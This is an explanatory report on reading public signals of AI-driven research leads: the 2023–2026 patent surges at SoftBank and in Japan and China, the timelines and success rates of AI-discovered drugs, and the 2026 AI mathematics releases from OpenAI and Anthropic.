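SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, is the largest owner in WIPO's ranking, with 2,985 generative AI patent families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they were published in 2025. Its patents on all subjects rose even more steeply. *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026), from the Tokyo law firm Sonoda & Kobayashi, counts 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 in 2026 by August. Toyota, the largest applicant in Japan in 2024, had 5,825 that year.

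The burst probably came from a campaign to collect ideas. In *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution*, a July 2023 letter to shareholders, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wrote that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months and that most would "turn out to be duds". He also described a staff competition that in ten days had collected about 52,000 suggestions for using generative AI. He did not mention patents in the letter, but TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* reported that he had set up five offices to file them. Applications filed in late 2023 would have become public in spring 2025, and *AI-Related Inventions in Japan* (2025), a presentation from the Japan Patent Attorneys Association, reports that more than 3,500 appeared that April.

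The applications fit this explanation. According to the JPAA, many of them, on subjects from energy to healthcare, share one structure, in which a system automatically identifies a problem and generates a solution. Sonoda & Kobayashi found that about 88% of SoftBank's applications published in 2025 and 2026 fall in a class that the Japan Patent Office uses to define business-related inventions. Some may prove valuable, but 10,600 applications of this kind are evidence that SoftBank wanted a large portfolio and could afford one, rather than evidence of strong research. AI also makes applications cheaper to write, so other companies can do the same without being better at research.

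The source of a still larger burst, in Japan, is not yet known. Applicants filed 82,188 patent applications there in December 2025, 169% more than in December 2024, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). That increase of about 51,600 applications was slightly more than Japan's increase for the whole year. Foreign applicants contributed little, since their filings rose only 1.5% in 2025, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *2026 JPO Status Report* (2026). Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026), a commentary on the same statistics, calls the surge "unusual" and gives no cause.

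SoftBank is an obvious candidate. It ran a public contest for generative AI ideas from August to October 2025 and took the rights to the entries. Outsiders can't check this until about June 2027, when the office should publish the December applications. The Japanese office examines an application only if someone requests it within three years of filing, and requests fell by 0.8% in 2025. If few of the December applicants have requested examination by the end of 2028, they probably wanted mainly to stop others from patenting the same ideas.

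#### Where the leading AI companies stand

OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to WIPO, mostly for product features such as text editing and image generation. SoftBank has about 85 times as many patent families in generative AI alone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has 1,083, the most of any American owner. Anthropic is not among the 25 largest owners, the smallest of which has 349. These numbers could miss patents that a company holds under another name, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

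A ranking by patents would therefore put SoftBank first and OpenAI nowhere near the top, yet OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results in October 2026. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Because OpenAI files so few applications, an observer has hardly any baseline for judging a burst. If it filed 350 next year, the tenfold rise could come from a wave of discoveries or from a new head of patents who chose to file more.

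The surge is therefore very weak evidence of who leads in AI-driven research, though it does suggest strongly that many organisations expect generative AI to be worth money and want to own parts of it. A better test would be to take one company's international patent families in ordinary fields such as chemicals, materials and chips, sort them by priority date and compare the recent filings with the company's earlier ones.

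### Earlier surges and their causes

Patent applications by American inventors began to climb steeply in the mid-1980s after decades of little growth. Many people blamed a federal appeals court, set up in 1982, that was friendlier to patent owners. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tested this and other explanations in *What Is Behind the Recent Surge in Patenting?* (1999) by working out what else should be true if each were correct.

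- If US law had simply become friendlier, foreign inventors should have rushed to file in the United States too, and Americans should have had no new reason to file abroad. Instead, American inventors filed more both at home and abroad.
- If large companies had bent the system in their favour, they should have accounted for most of the growth. Small and new patent owners took part as well.
- If a few fertile technologies such as biotechnology and software had caused the surge, it should have been concentrated there. It was spread across most fields.

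Kortum and Lerner ruled out other explanations and concluded that companies had become better at managing research and had moved it towards more practical problems. An explanation they did not consider could still be right, but their method is the most useful thing in this literature for someone who suspects an AI research lead. An actor with better AI should file more patent applications both at home and abroad, and in several fields, while its rivals do not. SoftBank's burst fails the check for several fields, because nearly nine-tenths of it is in one business class.

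In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found a different cause among 95 American semiconductor companies they studied between 1979 and 1995. Patents per dollar of research spending roughly doubled in the decade after 1982, even though the industry's managers said in surveys that patents were among the less effective ways to profit from an invention. Interviews helped explain why. Courts had begun to award large damages and shut down production lines. Companies with expensive factories could not risk that, so they built up patents that let them threaten to countersue and negotiate an exchange of rights. Hall and Ziedonis called this a "patent portfolio race" and found it was strongest among companies with the most capital tied up in factories.

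The two findings are compatible, since a legal change can drive filings in one industry without explaining a national surge. The semiconductor case is the more worrying precedent for AI. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres also has a lot to lose from a court order. If one AI company starts to build a patent portfolio, its rivals have a reason to follow. Patents per research dollar would then rise across the industry, which could look like AI making research more productive.

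#### Subsidies in China

From around 2000, Chinese provinces and cities refunded patent fees and often paid a bonus when a patent was granted. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?*, matched patents to data on large and medium-sized companies and estimated that the subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30%. They also found that subsidies encouraged narrower patents. They measured breadth by counting the nouns in a patent's claims, since each additional detail usually narrows what a claim covers. Companies that spent more on research still filed more patents, so the counts carried some information about research spending.

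Albert Hu, Peng Zhang and Lijing Zhao (2017) found in *China as number one?* that this link weakened during a later surge. Patents became less closely related to companies' research spending and productivity, which suggests that more owners wanted patents for reasons other than protecting inventions.

These grounds alone do not justify dismissing the 2024–25 figures. In 2021 the Chinese patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the middle of that year and to end all other patent subsidies by 2025. Most of the families in WIPO's recent count date from after the first deadline. Other rewards have continued, though, such as a lower tax rate for certified high-technology companies, which can use patents to qualify. A subsidy effect of 30%, or even 100%, could not by itself produce a 2.7-fold rise in two years.

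International filings support the view that Chinese research has also improved. China's applicants filed 73,718 PCT applications in 2025, compared with 52,617 from the United States, and Huawei has been the largest PCT applicant for nine years in a row. Some Chinese cities subsidised international filings too, so even these counts should be discounted. The safest comparisons are between a Chinese company's current and earlier filings, or between companies in the same city that could claim the same subsidies.

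### Inventions without a human inventor

Patent law also makes AI's contribution harder to identify, because most countries that have considered the question require inventors to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on applications around the world. A US appeals court rejected his argument in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also held that inventors must be natural persons, as the JPAA notes.

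People can still patent inventions they make with AI's help, but it is hard to decide how much help is too much. In February 2024 the US patent office told examiners to ask whether a human had contributed significantly, using a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. It withdrew that approach in November 2025 with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software. The guidance applies the ordinary legal standard of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The co-inventor test now applies only when several humans worked together.

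Suppose a chemist asks an AI for an electrolyte that works at −40 °C, and it returns a formula that works. She had the goal, but the AI supplied the complete idea, so it is doubtful that she conceived the invention. If she chose a family of compounds, rejected early suggestions and changed the formula herself, her claim to be the inventor is much stronger. Examiners normally accept the inventors that an applicant names, so either application could pass. The risk comes later, when a rival challenges the patent in court and asks to see the chemist's records of her work with the AI.

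An owner can respond by describing the chemist's work generously and the AI's hardly at all. US applications have no box for the AI's share of the work, and the new guidance does not add one. The owner can also change how its researchers work, so that a person always selects and modifies the candidates. Or it can file nothing and keep the formula secret, if it can earn money that way. All three responses make the AI's part harder to see, and owners are most tempted to use them when the AI did the most. The disclosure share for patents could therefore fall as AI research improves. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it should be smaller for medicines, because their makers need patents badly enough to make sure that a human plays a substantial part.

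Inventors' names still offer an indirect clue. If a company's filings per named inventor rise tenfold while its staff and patent policy stay the same, AI may be doing much of the inventing. But a high rate doesn't show that the inventions are valuable. Son came up with 630 in eight months, about 2.6 a day, and by his own account most of them were no good.

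## Read drug trials and approvals

A medicine leaves a longer public record than most inventions because its owner has to test it on people and persuade a regulator that it works. Approval is strong evidence that a discovery is real, but a drug that an AI finds today is unlikely to reach the market before the mid-2030s. Records from earlier stages of development are better evidence of who leads now, although companies have more freedom to withhold them.

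### From candidate to approval

Patents last 20 years from filing, so filing early leaves less protection once the drug is on sale. Companies therefore often wait to file until they are close to choosing a candidate, meaning a molecule to develop into a drug. The published application may describe hundreds of related molecules without identifying the chosen one.

After safety tests in the laboratory and in animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. In the United States it files an investigational new drug application, or IND, and can start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA keeps individual INDs confidential and won't confirm that one exists unless the company has already disclosed it, but it publishes the annual total. It received over 3,000 INDs in 2025, about as many as in recent years, so there was no general surge in new candidates.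 The total includes many applications from academic researchers, and some for drugs already on sale.

Human trials then run in three phases. The table uses the FDA's typical figures for these phases, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The figures for the other stages are rough.

| Stage | Usual length | Share that moves on | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | About a year | Varies widely | Patent applications, after the usual delay |
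| IND | 30 days | Most | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| Phase I: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Often a register entry |
| Phase II: first test of whether it works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | A register entry, and later the results |
| Phase III: comparison with a placebo or another treatment, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | A register entry, and later the results |
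| FDA review | 8–12 months | About 90%, eventually | Company announcements, then the decision |

The FDA's Phase III success rate looks low, since industry studies usually find that more than half of drugs pass that phase. At the FDA's rates, about 6% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If 55% passed Phase III instead, about 13% would. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) puts the figure at about 10%, with an average cost of more than $1 billion and a duration of about a decade. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites estimates of a success rate below 5% and 10.8 years for the three phases.

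#### What companies have to disclose

US law requires a company to register a trial in Phase II or later on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the company running the trial and describes the drug, the trial design, the planned number of patients and the expected finish date. Phase I trials are exempt, but companies register many of them anyway, to recruit volunteers and because leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that weren't registered at the start. The European and Chinese registers also cover Phase I, but a company that wanted to hide its first human trials could run them in the United States without registering them.

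Results can take longer to appear. The company has a year to post them after collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome, and can delay posting by up to two more years if it is still seeking the drug's first approval. Listed companies usually announce important results much sooner because investors need to know, while private companies have less reason to hurry.

The FDA doesn't normally announce that it has received an application to sell a drug, so outsiders depend on the company for that too. In September 2025 the FDA began publishing its rejection letters, so an observer can now check a company's account of a rejection against the regulator's. The FDA sent 19 of these letters in 2025, for 18 new drugs.

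### What 100 extra candidates would produce

Suppose an AI finds 100 extra drug candidates in January 2027, all good enough to pass the animal tests. Assume those tests take one year, Phase I takes one, Phase II two, Phase III three, and the application and review one. The later rows show two figures, one for each estimate of Phase III success.

| Date | What happens | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
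| January 2027 | The company chooses its candidates and files patents | 100 |
| January 2028 | Human trials begin | 100 |
| July 2028 | Patent offices publish the applications | 100, less any early failures |
| January 2029 | Phase I ends | 70 |
| January 2031 | Phase II ends | 23 |
| January 2034 | Phase III ends | 6 or 13 |
| January 2035 | The FDA decides | 6 or 11 |

A few drugs would arrive sooner, and many would take longer. If all 100 were cancer drugs, fewer than five would succeed, and those would typically reach the market around 2039.

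These approvals would not stand out in the national total. With a baseline of 50 approvals a year, the threshold for a burst is 74, or around 90 if the test allows for the actual variation in approvals. If all 11 drugs arrived in 2035, the total would be 61. Reaching 74 every year would take about 210 extra candidates a year at the higher Phase III rate, or about 420 at the lower one.

The extra drugs would be easier to notice if they all belonged to one company. A company that usually wins one approval a year would expect four in four years. If the extra drugs were approved in the same four years, its total would be 10 or 15. Chance alone would produce 10 or more approvals in about one of every 120 four-year periods, and 15 or more in about one of every 50,000.

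#### If the drugs were better

AI might also improve the candidates' chances of approval. In the most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs, 21 of 24 (87.5%) passed Phase I. That pass rate would add only one to three approvals, because most drugs fail in later phases. A higher pass rate in Phase II would increase approvals much more.

| Assumption | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Approved, if 27.5% pass Phase III | Approved, if 55% pass Phase III |
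|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA's typical rates | 70 | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| 87.5% pass Phase I | 88 | 29 | 7 | 14 |
| 87.5% pass Phase I and 60% pass Phase II | 88 | 53 | 13 | 26 |

In the most favourable case, all 26 extra approvals would come in one year and bring the total to 76, which just passes the simple test but is well short of 90.

#### If the FDA moved faster

The priority vouchers that aim to cut reviews to one or two months would bring the first approvals forward from January 2035 to about March 2034, but they would not shorten the seven years before the review. The FDA's first action under the scheme allowed an old antibiotic, Augmentin XR, to return to the market, so it is weak evidence of how the vouchers will work for new drugs.

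Accelerated approval saves more time. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company continues to test whether patients live longer or feel better. A drug that qualified after Phase II could reach the market in January 2032, or around March 2031 if it also had a voucher. It would not have to pass Phase III before approval. If all 23 candidates that passed Phase II qualified and the FDA approved 90% of them in one year, that year's total would rise to 71. This is an extreme case, because many diseases have no early measure that the FDA would accept.

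Faster review is also already part of the baseline. Of the 46 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2025, 33 used at least one of its four main programmes for speeding up development or review.

### AI-discovered drugs so far

As of mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. But the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that claims about the first such approval therefore depend on who decides which drugs count as AI-discovered.

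#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is one of the drugs that best fit the label. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and it blocks a protein called TNIK. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI both to choose the protein and to design the molecule. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

The Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. For 12 weeks, patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on the placebo. The difference is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error for those two groups overlap. The trial's main purpose was to test safety.

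In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a Phase III trial had taken rentosertib. The trial had been on ClinicalTrials.gov since at least July. It will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treating each for a year. The register gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. If the drug succeeds, China may well approve it first, and an observer who counts only FDA approvals would miss it. Of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2025, 30% already had approval in another country.

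#### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks the protein TYK2, is the drug closest to FDA approval, but it has a weaker claim to be AI-discovered. In two Phase III trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. It also cleared skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an existing drug that blocks the same protein. The FDA is giving its owner, Takeda, a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

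Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics, which had designed it with the software company Schrödinger. Schrödinger (2024) describes a method based largely on physics, in which the team simulated how tightly each possible molecule would bind to TYK2 and to similar proteins that the drug should not affect. Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Takeda's programme lead credited AI with the design in an interview with Dermatology Times, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, disagrees. AIAIAI.FYI reports that he would not call a molecule that Nimbus found in 2020 the first AI drug.

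Tummino's view is more useful for judging a research lead. Zasocitinib shows that computation can help people design a very good drug for a target they already understand. The AI that could give a company a lead in 2026 is a different technology, and an approval in March would not be evidence of which company has it.

#### Where to draw the line

Under a loose definition, the "first AI drug" could already be approved. The FDA approved lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer on 23 September 2026. Relay Therapeutics designed it with the help of long simulations of how its target protein moves, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as an AI drug could reasonably count lirafugratinib too.

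Other drugs fall in between. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that an existing asthma drug also targets. The company is testing it in two Phase III trials of 786 people each and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

An observer can avoid much of the argument over AI's role in a drug by recording separately whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule or improved one that people had found. An AI that repeatedly picks new targets that turn out to work does something drug companies find very hard. Better molecules for familiar targets are valuable, but more companies can make them.

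### Whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often

An analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), quoted by IntuitionLabs, found that 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, an average of fewer than two per company. A 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. The two counts use different definitions, so the difference between them does not show how fast the number grew. According to a separate IntuitionLabs article, 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development at the time of the 2024 study, or about 1%, were AI-discovered.

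The 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I come from Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they also found four successes out of ten in Phase II. If the true Phase I success rate were the FDA's typical 70%, there would be about a 4% chance of 21 or more successes out of 24, so the result is moderately good evidence of an advantage. The Phase II result is almost uninformative because four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

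*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI can help design molecules with good properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI may not predict any better than people do.

The Phase I results may look good because most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues for this argument. A fair test would compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, much of the information on outcomes also comes from the companies themselves, and they use the "AI-discovered"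 label inconsistently. A young company that needs to impress investors may also move a doubtful drug into Phase II when a larger one would drop it, and this would count as a Phase I success.

Several prominent drugs have since failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals saw only limited benefit from its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Such failures are normal in drug development, so they don't show that AI makes worse drugs. But there is no good evidence yet that AI-discovered drugs do better than others after Phase I.

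These results also come from older AI. A drug that finished Phase II by 2023 was probably designed on a computer before 2020. If the models of 2026 are much better at choosing targets, Phase II results will start to show it around 2030.

### Signs that come before approval

Trial starts are the best early sign. In the example, a company that normally takes five new drugs into human trials each year would take 105 in 2028, seven years before the typical approval. Fourteen would be enough to count as a burst. Starting trials is also a much more expensive way to look productive than filing patents. A hundred Phase I trials need between 2,000 and 10,000 volunteers and enough of each drug to give them. A rich company could still push weak candidates into trials, so a burst of starts shows only that it has many candidates and believes in them enough to pay for testing.

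Phase II results show whether that belief was right. If a third of drugs normally pass, a company with 20 results would need 14 successes to clear the one-in-a-thousand threshold. The observer should also check that the company did not just choose easy targets. In the example, enough Phase II results would be available by 2031 to detect a real improvement, about four years before most approvals.

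Licensing deals can be informative even earlier, because the buyer has usually seen confidential data. The most useful number is the upfront payment. Eli Lilly's March 2026 agreement with Insilico is worth up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million of that, about 4%, was upfront, and the rest depends on later success. Takeda, by contrast, guaranteed Nimbus $4 billion in cash for zasocitinib in December 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. This came after good Phase II results and more than four years before the FDA was due to decide. Nimbus Therapeutics (2022) had presented the drug's chemical structure only that August.

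Deals matter especially for AI companies that don't run trials. If one of them licensed 20 candidates to 20 drug companies, each partner would register one trial, so no partner's record would look unusual. An observer should therefore trace each drug back to the company that discovered it. A deal's price, however, reflects the value of the drug rather than the quality of the AI, and a large company may pay for access to a fashionable technology.

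Manufacturing orders are less useful because they appear late. A company has to arrange large-scale production before a launch, so outsiders may see new factories or contracts with outside manufacturers a year or two before approval, but by then the Phase III trial has usually been on a public register for years. Orders can still help show how many patients the company expects to treat, although a factory often makes several drugs and contracts rarely name them all.

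A company can't sell a medicine widely in secret. It needs approval in each country, and the approved label gives the active ingredient, the uses and the known side effects. Doctors and insurers have to know what they are prescribing or paying for. Chemists at a rival company can also buy an ordinary pill and work out the structure of its active ingredient. A government could give an undisclosed drug to its soldiers, or a private clinic could sell one illegally to a few rich patients, but neither would earn anything like the $5 billion a year that some analysts predict for zasocitinib.

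The company can still keep quiet about how it found the drug and how many other candidates it has. With a stock of 100, it could take one a year into trials and look like any other successful drug company. Waiting is expensive, though, because it delays sales and a rival might patent the same molecules first.

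## Read published solutions to open scientific problems

The clearest example so far of a burst produced by AI is in mathematics. A proof needs no factory, trial or licence, and experts can start checking it on the day it appears. An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in May 2026, and the company announced the result about two weeks later, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. But a company chooses which problems to try and which solutions to publish, so the number of solutions means little unless outsiders know how many problems it attempted.

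### What AI solved in 2026

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture |
| 1 August | OpenAI | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 24 November | OpenAI | The exact exponent of matrix multiplication, and a new kind of algorithm for linear programming |

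The unit-distance problem is to find the most pairs of dots that can be exactly one unit apart, given a number of dots on a page. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed his limit. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Anthropic reported days later that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If OpenAI had a lead on this kind of problem, it was probably short. But the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI had already announced that the conjecture was false. Most experts had tried to prove it, and the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought they would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

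The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Forty-five days later, a mathematician at a rival company proved the whole hypothesis.

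Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). When he tried to rewrite it in ordinary prose, the text passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

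In October, OpenAI proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes at most about n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved that no method can do substantially better, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Another result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation.

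OpenAI and Anthropic publish so differently that neither the number of results nor the most famous result settles which company has the better AI. OpenAI is far ahead by number of results, but Anthropic comes first if only the most famous result counts. Alpöge had also used Claude in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, in three or more dimensions.

### The October release as data

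OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the company published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

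Leech and colleagues also report that 42% "come with a complete Lean certificate", which almost certainly means 42% of the 372 problems (about 156) rather than of the 722 manuscripts (about 303). The figure appears among others for the problems, and the repository files its Lean notes under problem numbers. The difference matters because many problems have several manuscripts, and a Lean proof of a minor companion result does not confirm the main one. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the most prominent problems and labelled the main result as formalised for 19. For five others, OpenAI had formalised only companion or supporting results.

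A valid Lean proof can fail to solve the problem mathematicians care about if its formal statement differs from that problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a theorem "true and off target". Readers can rule this out by reading the formal statement, which is usually short even when the proof is very long. Xie, who used AI for the first reading of each paper, judged the statement faithful for 17 of the 19 and had inspected the other two only partly.

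Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen, according to Liu. That is 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with mistakes is probably much higher. Liu's team ran its checking program, OSVerify, on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held once the papers were corrected. An observer should therefore keep separate error rates for papers that need repair and for false results, because repairs are normal in research mathematics and only false results reduce the size of the burst.

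The results also depend on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other results from the same release, and neither had a Lean proof when Xie surveyed them. If either is wrong, this proof fails. The release is still far too large to explain by chance, but it provides fewer than 372 independent pieces of evidence.

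#### How long OpenAI held the results

The file names in OpenAI's repository include dates. Of the files that Leech and colleagues link to, the paper on the zeta function is dated 30 September, two others are dated 6 October, the day of the release, and one is dated 7 October. Since one date falls after the release, the dates evidently record when OpenAI last changed each manuscript. They cannot be used to work out when the model found a proof or how long OpenAI held it before the release.

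Other clues give a wider range. One manuscript acknowledges a preprint that another mathematician posted on 22 September, so OpenAI was still working on the text in the two weeks before the release. OpenAI's announcement links the model to its Navier–Stokes result, published on 8 September, so the model had existed for at least four weeks by the release. It averaged about 13 results a day if it found all 372 in those four weeks, or about three a day if the work took four months.

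Computing time would not have delayed the release much. The 372 results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, or about 1,100 hours in total. If each failed attempt took as long, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, which 1,000 copies of the model could finish in half a day. The release date probably depended much more on how long people needed to check and write up the proofs, and on when OpenAI wanted to publish.

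### Why the number attempted matters

The number of problems solved equals the number attempted multiplied by the success rate. A company can therefore solve ten times as many problems with the same AI by attempting ten times as many.

In August, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 but did not give the number of problems attempted, as Willison (2026) pointed out the same day. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is right and the ten were the only successes, the success rate was 2%.

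The number of results then rose 37-fold between August and October because OpenAI tried eight times as many problems and succeeded 4.7 times as often. Only the higher success rate would suggest a better model, and even that is doubtful, because OpenAI described the ten as "a selection" and may have had others, and because the October problems may have been easier. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Changes in the model's ability can't plausibly explain a success rate that went from 45% to 2% to 9%. The sets of problems must have been very different, or the companies and the people spreading rumours were counting different things.

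Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a successful attempt in October cost $100–$1,000. If failures cost the same, each result cost OpenAI about $1,100–$11,000, because it made nearly eleven attempts per result. That is still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

The model's success rate also affects how many of the results are likely to be wrong. Suppose the model writes a plausible proof every time it fails, and the company's reviewers miss one wrong proof in a hundred. With 4,000 attempts and 372 real solutions, they would miss about 36 wrong proofs. With 400 attempts and the same 372 solutions, they would probably miss none. A large release of unformalised proofs from a model with a low success rate therefore needs more checking. Lean removes this problem for the proofs it covers.

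Repeated attempts also make published solutions harder to interpret. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2.4% of the time would reach 9.3% with four tries at each problem. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted answers to ten research problems set by outsiders, and its *first proof submissions* acknowledges that for some of them it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". OpenAI says that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, but that statement describes the attempts that worked and doesn't rule out earlier tries at the same problems.

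### What the results reveal about an unreleased model

By the evening of 6 October, an outsider could infer that a model available only inside OpenAI was able to solve problems that had resisted experts for decades, in fields from number theory to mathematical physics, usually with little computing. The paper on the zeta function is an exception, since OpenAI acknowledges that it did not come from the standard procedure. The model was also doing more than searching for lucky examples, because only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples and most of the others prove a general statement.

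Xie looked for new ideas in the 38 prominent results and found many new lemmas and constructions. Xie also found that the model had repeatedly applied established methods from one field in another, but found no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole fields. This suggests that the model has exceptional knowledge and can work on a problem for exceptionally long, although people had already stated the problems it solved.

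OpenAI withheld most of the information that would answer harder questions. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten. For the other 362, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt contained a hint, such as a promising method or the likely answer. Small changes in wording can matter. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, mathematics enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős's problems, found that it did badly if they told it the answer was unknown. They had to present the problem as easier than it was, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

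The roughly 3,600 unsuccessful attempts would be even more useful. They would show which fields the model is weak in, how close it came, and whether it can tell when it has failed. A rival could also run its own model on the same problems and compare the results. If the rival solved 300, OpenAI would have little or no lead, and if it solved ten, the lead would be large. With only the successes, the comparison would be biased, because OpenAI's model is known to be good at those problems and their solutions are already public.

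### Problem lists that a company does not control

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems Erdős posed and records which ones are solved. When Quanta Magazine wrote about it in 2026, the list had 565 solved and 652 open problems. Companies didn't choose the problems, so an observer can calculate a success rate without relying on companies for the list.

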